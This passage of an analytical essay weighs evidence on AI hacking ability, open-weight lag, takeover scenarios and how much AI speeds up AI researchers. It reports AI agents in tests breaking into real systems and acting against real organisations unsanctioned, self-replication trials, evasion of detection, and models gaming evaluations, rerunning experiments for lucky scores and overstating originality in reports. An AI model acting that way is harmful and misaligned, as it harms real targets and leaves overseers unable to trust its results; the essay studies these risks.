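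Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend implied. The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted the token cap. Researchers cannot use a suite to estimate the 80 percent horizon of a model that hardly ever fails its tasks. AISI could not tell whether the two models' results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

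Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found similar growth using a different set of 291 tasks and the help of ten professional security experts. Its doubling times were 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. An earlier, smaller study, Peters (2025), *Extending cyber task horizons*, used five existing benchmarks and found a doubling time of about five months. It put the best models' 50 percent horizon at only 6 minutes in June 2025.

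| Estimate | Doubling time | Horizon reached |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | over an hour at 50 percent, in mid-2025 |
| AISI, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 16 minutes at 80 percent, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | about 3 hours at 50 percent, for the best models of early 2026 |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | same models |
| Peters, June 2025 | about 5 months | 6 minutes at 50 percent |

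The recent growth rates agree quite well, but AISI's 50 percent horizon for mid-2025 is more than ten times as long as the one in Peters (2025), *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*. Peters concedes that the human completion times may be a large part of the reason. If the horizon doubles every five months, a tenfold error in its level equals about 17 months of progress.

Hacking ability is not clearly advancing faster than other software skills either. AISI's figure of 4.7 months is close to the 4.2 months it calculates from METR's software data for roughly the same period. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees hacking ability as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. If so, high scores in hacking and in programming are partly the same evidence counted twice, and neither is a good guide to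 how soon AI will master less similar work.

### What the token cap hides

An agent working on a long task uses tokens to read files, try things, record what it has learned and recover from mistakes. When it fails under a token cap, it may have lacked the skill or just run out of tokens. When Lyptus Research raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million, the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the doubling time Lyptus estimates, that increase equals about ten months of progress.

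The token cap probably also makes growth look slower than it is. Earlier models got stuck quickly, so a larger budget rarely helped them. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that newer models gain far more from extra tokens, so a fixed budget understates their ability more.

AISI keeps the cap so that models from different years can be compared, and because without it success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. But 2.5 million tokens is a tiny budget for a criminal, let alone a state. AISI paid about $85 for a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6, so 2.5 million tokens would cost about $2 at the same average price.

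Evaluations can also overstate hacking ability. Unless the examiners notice, a model that reaches the answer by exploiting the test itself gets credit for a skill it may not have. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

### Simulated company networks

AISI's "cyber ranges" are simulated networks in which each step of an attack depends on the last. The Last Ones simulates a company with about 20 machines, and a full attack has 32 steps that would take an expert roughly 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, the AI starts with access to the network, and the designers have left a route for it to find. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It found that each doubling of the computing power used during the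 attack added about the same amount of progress, with no sign of a plateau.

By May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, making it the first model to complete both. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, since 3 successes could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. But the exact rate hardly matters for an attacker who can retry without consequences, because a 30 percent chance per attempt gives a 97 percent chance of at least one success in ten.

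AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It follows standard defensive practice and has no planted attack route. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The work took five months, and AISI expected the range to stay difficult for some time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the details.

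| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The hours in the table are the time the AI spent, so they are not time horizons. AISI could not say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so the result cannot extend the earlier trend line. The range went from unsolved to saturated between one model and the next, and the two models that solved it differ only in cost and time, which were lower for the later model. AISI observed that these two models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, whereas earlier models had mostly applied known techniques.

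Zero Energy was still easier than a real target in some respects. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), it had automated security controls but no people monitoring the network and responding to attacks. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker had fewer ways in but also less to search. A configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, roughly equivalent to an existing foothold in the network. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the test measured their underlying ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

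The most serious of these limits is the lack of a security team. An AI on an undefended network can keep trying things after setting off alarms, but on a defended network a single noisy mistake may lead someone to disconnect the machine it is using, close the security gap and search for other traces of the attack. The 97 percent in the example above assumes ten independent attempts, which a competent defender would not allow. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", and that may be right for this environment, where the models can probably do more than they showed. The same performance would still achieve less against active defenders.

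### Unknown flaws in real software

The security firm Irregular tests whether AI can find weaknesses in products that people use. It gives models current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws, and a goal that Irregular can verify. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 such challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also discovered several flaws that were unknown to the products' makers, including one in a widely used database system and others in a browser component and a mobile phone. Irregular had turned off one layer of protection in the browser test, so that flaw alone would not have compromised an ordinary user.

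These results are harder to dismiss than a score on a range because nobody knew beforehand that the flaws existed, but they are less useful for measuring how difficult the problems were. Irregular grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, but its predictions evidently did not match what is difficult for an AI. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 percent of the easy challenges and 17 percent of the hard ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Only the top group, which Irregular calls "Elite", was clearly harder for the models, and neither solved any of it.

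Irregular also tested whether the models could avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent and its predecessor 51 percent, though the evasion tests are part of a set of only 22 small challenges and could miss a modest improvement. GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at finding and using flaws but apparently not at staying hidden, and an attack on a defended network needs both abilities. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

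### Evidence from outside the laboratory

News about AI and hacking mixes cases where an AI acted on its own, people used AI as a tool, or more people were looking for flaws and reporting them.

The PHP flaws of October 2026 are an example of people using AI as a tool. PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) that its maintainers had fixed two critical flaws that security researchers found in audits using OpenAI and Google models. Five days later, the only successful attacks SC Media UK knew of were on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately made vulnerable. The episode is good evidence that AI helps experts find serious flaws in widely used software, but not that an AI could have planned and carried out an attack with them.

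A person was also involved in the attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found a method that effectively halves the scheme's key strength. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. No system was using HAWK yet, so the result gave nobody access to anything. The work resembles research more than hacking, because the model had to find a new idea that experts could then check. It is a sign of narrow ability that may be more relevant to AI R&D than to break-ins.

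Counts of repaired flaws are more ambiguous. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. The NCSC credits AI with speeding up both discovery and repair. But the flaws already existed, and the number found depends on how hard people look. Neither that article, from early November, nor *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), from September, describes a matching rise in attacks.

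Three weeks later, Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The agency added that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers only what a typical criminal could already get. People choose the targets, and software agents then do the work faster and more cheaply. Some of the rise may come from better reporting, since investigators recognize a popular tool more often once they know what it looks like.

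Clear cases of autonomy outside a simulation have come from safety and security tests. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents in a security evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that the agents acted autonomously and that Hugging Face needed real effort to fend them off. Over the same summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during evaluations, though Martin notes that most got in by basic means. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own routine tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. These events are strong evidence that AI can act against real targets without being instructed to, but weaker evidence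 of exceptional skill, because basic methods work only where someone has left a system exposed.

### How soon other people get the same ability

The strongest models are closed, so their developers control access and can block misuse. But anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. When tests find an ability in a closed model, defenders have until open-weight models match it before almost any attacker can use it.

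AISI estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that an open one matches and comparing their release dates. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on the short tasks, but only as well as one from November 2025 on the ranges. Lyptus Research had earlier found a lag of 5.7 months.

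The lag for another open-weight model, Kimi K3, was short when measured by first success but clearly longer when measured by reliability. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in July 2026, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But it succeeded in only 1 of 10 attempts, and on average it reached step 17 of 32, while the leading American models got past step 28. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the US government's AI testing center, also tested models on 41 known flaws in a browser component. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, whereas the leading models did so on 20 of the flaws on average.

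If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, one with similar ability to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, would appear between March and June 2027. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps. The lag has no direct bearing on which abilities AI acquires first, but a short lag reduces the time between AI gaining a narrow ability and people using it. AI hacking could therefore become widespread while most businesses are still working out how to use AI at all.

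### From breaking into a network to a takeover

OpenAI calls its published threshold for extreme hacking ability "Critical". A model meets it if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities* quotes the company's announcement that Astra was the first model to qualify. Zero Energy supports the rating on the second criterion. Irregular found that no attack succeeded against a fully hardened target, which does not quite contradict the rating but shows that whether a model meets the threshold depends heavily on how "hardened" is defined.

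Even a model at this level is some way from being able to take over. It would have to enter many defended networks, stay hidden in them long enough to matter, and keep control once people discovered it and began disconnecting machines and restoring backups. It would also have to turn access to computers into lasting power over money, infrastructure or armed force, which takes more than hacking. Unless it had human allies, it would need its own computers to run on. In AISI's simplified tests of whether models can copy themselves to other machines, the success rate rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, but AISI had seen no model try to copy itself spontaneously.

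*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists advantages for attackers and defenders. An attacker needs only one success and can choose the target and the moment. Defenders design the network, can watch it and can recover from damage. For ordinary crime, the attacker's advantages may be decisive. With a 10 percent chance of getting into each of 50 companies, the chance of getting into at least one is 99.5 percent. But if a takeover required holding all 50 networks without discovery, a 90 percent chance of success at each would give a 0.5 percent chance of succeeding at all of them, and a 99 percent chance at each would give 61 percent.

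Those calculations wrongly treat the networks as independent. A defender who discovered an attack could alert all the others, and a flaw in software they all use could open many networks at once. Some routes to a takeover also don't require breaking into many networks. An AI that gained control of its own developer's computers would have to defeat only one organization, and it would start on the inside, much as the models did in AISI's ranges. The present results are worryingly relevant to that scenario, but they are only a first step toward a simultaneous attack on governments and infrastructure.

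Hacking tests therefore fit the narrow-first order better than the broad-first one, but they don't establish it. AI solved Zero Energy in every completed run in the same season that none of the models in Hong's tests of everyday work met the standard for an employee. But a simulated network with a clear goal and no opponents is a tidy, checkable task. Hacking a network while people try to stop the attack is much messier and would be a fairer comparison with office work, but AISI's published results do not include it.

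Tests of that kind are hard to build. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that simpler settings are no longer enough to test AI, and that useful tests probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They warn that such tests cost much more and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. AISI plans to add active defenses to its ranges, and the next version of Zero Energy will test separately whether a model can break in from outside and what it can do when it starts with access.

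A test of takeover-level hacking would have to go further. It could use a dozen separate networks of different kinds, each with professional defenders who have AI tools and do not know when the attack will begin. The AI would start outside all of them and have weeks rather than hours. Examiners would record how many networks it held at once, how long it stayed hidden, and what it still controlled a week after the defenders had responded. A team of human experts would attack the same networks for comparison. If an AI kept control of most of the networks for a month, hacking would no longer be the main obstacle to a takeover. A failure would be less informative, because a larger budget or the next model might succeed, as GPT-6 Astra did at Zero Energy after GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt.

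## Estimating how much AI speeds up the people who build it

Hacking tests measure what AI can do without people. Most AI research still involves people, so it also matters how much faster they work with AI's help. This speedup, called uplift, is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the same researcher would have achieved in the same month without AI. Randomized trials come closest to showing this. Counts of code and finished software cover far more people but don't rule out other explanations, and staff surveys rely on people's guesses about how much they would have done without AI. Another approach is to give AI a research question and see how far it gets alone.

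### Randomized trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes the best-known trial, which METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects, on which they had worked for five years on average. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, so any difference in working time between the two groups of tasks should be due to AI or luck. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

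The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, but their working time rose by 19 percent (with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent). Afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them 20 percent. They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, when it had made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The measured slowdown is out of date, since the models they used are far behind current ones. The gap between belief and measurement is still relevant, because hardly any other experiments have both asked people how much AI sped them up and measured it.

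METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). It estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18 percent for the returning developers and by 4 percent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the figures unreliable and probably too low.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. If a developer has one such task and eight two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, AI halves the total time from 36 hours to 18. But if the developer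 leaves out the 20-hour task, the trial will measure no effect.

Developers also found it hard to record their time when they did something else while an AI agent was working. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had disallowed AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a re-analysis of the data, found speed-ups of 5 to 25 percent depending on the task and the developer. Its overall estimate was about 20 percent, based on values deliberately chosen to favor large speed-ups. But a re-analysis cannot include tasks that developers never submitted.

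METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up meaningfully, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. Better AI will make the problem worse, because developers will lose more by working without it. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, or trials in which each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. The people who rely on AI most would be the least likely to join the second kind.

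### Counting code and finished software

Companies already record how much code their staff produce, so researchers can study output without asking anyone to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are bundles of code changes that a developer submits for approval. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

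That doubling overstates the effect of AI, because other things changed at the company too. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output with the change among other developers there whose AI use stayed the same in those months. They estimated that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 as of April 2026. The gain was about 12 percent when developers started using AI and grew as they used it more. Two other statistical methods put the average effect at 14 to 18 percent, with weak statistical support, but they treat the steep company-wide rise in early 2026 as unrelated to AI.

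Developers don't seem to have responded to the public target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to check, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of the changes later, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. These figures don't measure how much the additional code was worth.

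The age of the code may explain part of the difference from METR's first trial, which used mature projects. AI raised output by 44 percent in codebases started since 2022 but by only about 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller effect could be due to chance.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined how far AI's gains in writing code carry through to released software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Commits (saved sets of changes) rose by as much as 180 percent, while projects rose by 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. The gains also shrank at every step for interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside a developer.

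| Increase after 21 to 30 weeks | All interactive agents | Claude Code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% | 981% |
| Commits | 109% | 199% |
| Pull requests | 65% | 146% |
| Releases | 20% | 29% |

Developers may also adopt new tools when they are about to be busy anyway. Developers who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI, had a lasting 23 percent increase in commits, so this timing could explain some, but not most, of the increase after adopting AI tools. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work people still have to do to review, test and release the software. They also found more new apps in four online marketplaces but no increase in the use of new apps. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer thinks people have to do some of the remaining work because AI isn't good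 at it, so better models may remove part of the bottleneck.

A release is still an imperfect measure of final output, because one release can contain more or better work than another. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, which includes nearly everything an AI company's researchers write.

In research, the nearest equivalent of a release is a discovery. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) plotted public discoveries and found in August that people were finding security flaws much faster than before and mathematical results somewhat faster. It found no dramatic change for optimizations, which are probably the closest of the three to everyday AI research. AI companies may be finding optimizations without publishing them.

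### The bottleneck formula

Suppose AI speeds up one part of a job and leaves the rest unchanged. If people keep doing the same mix of work, the whole job speeds up by

*speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)*

where *f* is the share of working time that the accelerated part used to take and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. If half the work becomes 8 times faster, the job takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.5625 of the original time, so the whole becomes about 1.8 times faster. Even if that half took no time at all, the speed-up would be only 2.

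Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It implies that the overall speed-up grows more when AI takes on new parts of the job than when it gets faster at the parts it already does. Making the coding half of the work 100 times faster instead of 8 times would raise the overall speed-up only from 1.8 times to 2.0. Applying the eightfold speed-up to 80 percent of the work would raise it to 3.3.

People do more of a task once it takes less time, which makes "how much faster?" ambiguous. A researcher who used to spend half their time coding might now code 8 times faster and still spend half their time on it. That researcher produces 8 times as much code and the same amount of everything else, so the uplift depends on what one compares.

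| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much faster could the researcher do the *old* mix of work? | 1.8 times |
| How much more *valuable* is the new output? | 2.8 times |
| How much longer would the *new* mix of work have taken without AI? | 4.5 times |

The last figure is the largest because it counts the extra code at the time it would have taken to write without AI. Without AI, the coding would take 8 × 0.5 = 4 times the present working time, plus 0.5 for everything else. But the researcher would never have written most of the extra code by hand. An interactive dashboard might take an hour with AI instead of two days and still contribute little to the project.

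The middle figure comes from the Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard economic model in which extra code keeps adding value, but less and less, if the amount of other work stays the same. With equal weights on coding and other work, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Output would rise less if the research depended more heavily on the other work.

### What Anthropic's code output implies

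In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) tried to work out what the figure implies for a researcher's total output, and arrived at the same 2.8 by assuming that:

- researchers spent half their time coding before they had AI
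- AI speeds up nothing except coding
- a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code
- researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most progress.

Anthropic's figure measures how much code people produced, so it could reflect faster coding or more time spent coding. If code is of little use without other work, researchers would move their time away from coding, and it would take a 23-fold coding speed-up to produce 8 times as much code. If code is a good substitute for other work, they would spend 83 percent of their time on it, and a 4.8-fold speed-up would be enough. The uplift is between 2.7 and 2.9 in both cases. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

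The assumption about the value of a line is much weaker. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If AI makes Anthropic's code 1.83 times as long for the same function, the eightfold increase becomes 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to about 2. Kwa quotes Nate Rush, a co-author of that trial, who finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on one metric. If the code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold, and the square-root rule would give an uplift of 1.6.

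The GitHub study supports Rush. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, which makes human work a severe bottleneck. Kwa rejects values that low for Anthropic, because coding would have to be more than 100 times faster to explain the eightfold output. This argument assumes that researchers write code only when it is the best use of their time. If they also write it because it is easy or enjoyable, the elasticity could be low and much of the new code nearly useless. The two elasticities don't measure exactly the same thing, but the GitHub result makes 2.8 look more like an upper estimate.

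An uplift of 2.8 would make AI improve less than 2.8 times as fast, because research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of progress grows with labor raised to 0.55 and computing power raised to 0.45. If computing power stayed the same, an uplift of 2.8 would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. This is one reason METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which estimates acceleration, is not a direct check on uplift.

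### Asking the staff

Surveys are cheap, and companies can repeat them with every new model. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. The median answer for speed was 3 times. Speed would be expected to increase more than value if people use AI for many additional low-value tasks.

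There are good reasons to doubt even the lower answers. The median respondent recalled that their uplift in March 2025 was 1.3, but METR's trial measured a slowdown among other programmers at roughly that time. METR's own staff, who know about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

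Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. The company expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower. The question asked about projects that people would have worked on even without AI, but METR suspects that respondents to such polls think of the tasks they do now. In the coding example, that error would turn an uplift of 2.8 into 4.5. Dividing the poll result by 1.5, the factor by which developers overestimated in the first trial, may not correct it, because nobody knows whether people still overestimate by that much or whether Anthropic's staff ever did.

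Surveys are more useful for tracking changes, as long as the wording and respondents stay the same. METR recommends asking about value rather than speed, and asking managers rather than the people who use the tools.

### Letting AI do the research alone

Uplift can be large even if AI cannot do any research on its own. Companies publish examples of what their models have achieved without help, but as METR (2026) points out, such reports are biased toward successes. Two tests from 2026 are more informative because the researchers also published the failures.

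*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could match a recent human invention they had not seen, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each a strong existing method and 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips, without internet access, and asked them to invent something better. Sol's method, apparently copied from older techniques, achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, or 35 percent on a generous reading that ignores how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

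Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, Sol did not mention them, and both exaggerated how original their methods were. Someone therefore has to check every result even when AI does the work, and that checking becomes part of the slow share in the bottleneck formula.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions whose answers can't be measured by a single score. They gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the results as they would a conference submission, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

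The AI did all the engineering. It ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty rented machines and produced complete papers, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted it would get stuck on technical errors. Its decisions about the research were much worse. In one project it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. It dropped its most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later criticized, but the AI added caveats instead of changing the research. It left more than half of its model budget unspent in both projects.

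Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate on self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study. But they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

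AI does far better on some problems with a fixed score. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the AI safety problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. But humans chose the problem and the scoring, and the method did not work cleanly on larger models. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 achieved a state-of-the-art result in training a small image classifier quickly, but also gamed the task.

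AI still seems to have weaknesses in engineering as well as judgment. Epoch AI's task also had a score, yet newer models did not match the human method even when they already knew about it. GPT-6 Astra did best, rebuilding part of the method. Fable 5.1 started to build it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Similarly, in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI took a few poor results as proof that an idea was wrong. Training experiments are noisy and expensive, so carrying them out includes deciding whether to trust a result. That decision is much easier when a score is quick and cheap to get.

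How much this weakness slows AI progress depends on how much of that progress needs such decisions. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling things up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. If open-ended work takes up 20 percent of researchers' time and AI cannot help with it, the speed-up is at most fivefold under the bottleneck formula. Research would still be enormously faster, but it could not continue without people.

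### Which estimates deserve most weight

A randomized trial would be the best evidence if developers still accepted working without AI. Many don't, so the most reliable estimates now compare each person's output with their own earlier work, measuring output as close as possible to a finished, useful product. Pull requests are a better measure than lines of code, and releases are better still. Surveys deserve the least weight. Tests of autonomous research instead measure whether AI could replace the researchers, and they are better evidence of that than any estimate of speedup.

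These studies support an uplift from coding tools of roughly 1.3 to 2.8 in spring 2026. The low end comes from the rise in releases on GitHub, and the high end is Kwa's calculation before adjusting for longer or less useful code. The true figure for AI researchers could be higher if AI also helps them with planning and analysis, and newer models have probably raised it since. A better measure for an AI company would be the number of research ideas per researcher per year that improved a finished model, but the companies mostly publish code counts and polls.

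Even a precise figure would be limited evidence that AI research and hacking ability are advancing ahead of economy-wide automation, because the same tools also raise output outside AI companies. For example, the firm that He and colleagues studied sells customer-support software. GitHub users who adopted Claude Code changed about 11 times as many lines as before, compared with Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code. The two counts use different methods, but they give no sign that AI helps Anthropic's engineers more than it helps programmers elsewhere. Uplift would be stronger evidence if it were clearly larger for AI researchers than for other programmers, and larger for programmers than for other office workers.

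## Reading automation and the pace of progress inside AI companies

An AI company knows things about its own research that outsiders can only estimate, such as how its researchers spend their days, how much computing power its AI agents use and how fast its unreleased models are improving. These internal records are the best evidence of whether faster researchers also produce better AI sooner. If they don't, their speed won't affect whether AI research and hacking ability advance ahead of economy-wide automation.

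### What a company could record

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Four concern human oversight. The other ten help show how far AI has taken over the work, and the table covers six of them.

| Metric | Change that would suggest automation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | It falls | AI that makes each researcher more productive can also be a reason to hire more |
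| How researchers spend their time | Less coding, more checking of AI's work | Tracking software intrudes on privacy, and time saved may go to work of little value |
| Division of computing power | More goes to running AI inside the company | Companies also run models internally to test them and to produce training data |
| Capital share (computing as a percentage of research spending) | It rises | It also rises when a company simply buys more chips |
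| Permissions given to AI | AI may take important actions without approval | A permission does not show how often AI uses it, or how well |
| Compute efficiency | The computing power needed for a given test score falls faster | It does not show whether people or AI found the improvement |

Capital share is easy to misread because it can rise whether or not AI is replacing researchers. Suppose a company spends $8 billion a year on computing and $2 billion on researchers, which is a capital share of 80 percent. If AI lets the company halve its research staff, the share rises to 89 percent. The share also rises to 89 percent if the company keeps everyone and doubles its computing budget to train a larger model. Headcount would distinguish the two cases. So would the split of computing power between training and running models, because AI agents that replace people use it to run models. Chan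 and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together for this kind of reason.

Compute efficiency is the only one of the six measures that tracks progress itself. It doubles in a year if a model can reach the same score with half the computing power. These gains multiply, so if efficiency used to triple every year and the pace doubles, it now rises ninefold a year rather than sixfold.

Measuring AI's share of research requires a list of research tasks. Epoch AI's proposed catalog of AI research tasks, modeled on O\*NET, would provide one. If several companies rated the same catalog, their answers would be comparable. Epoch AI also has a scale for how much of a task AI does, which Anthropic has started to use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for August 2026, in which Claude "led" 26 percent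 of the company's research and development work and was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent.

AI "leads" a task if it completes most of the work after a general request, even though a person supervises, corrects and approves. The 26 percent also depends on whether one counts tasks or the time they take. If AI leads five tasks out of ten but those five used to take up only a fifth of researchers' time, its share is 50 percent by number and 20 percent by time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's data by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and has plausibly almost automated it by the end of that year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves its successors.) The extrapolation assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate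 than the first, which is doubtful given the failures of judgment in the tests of autonomous research.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

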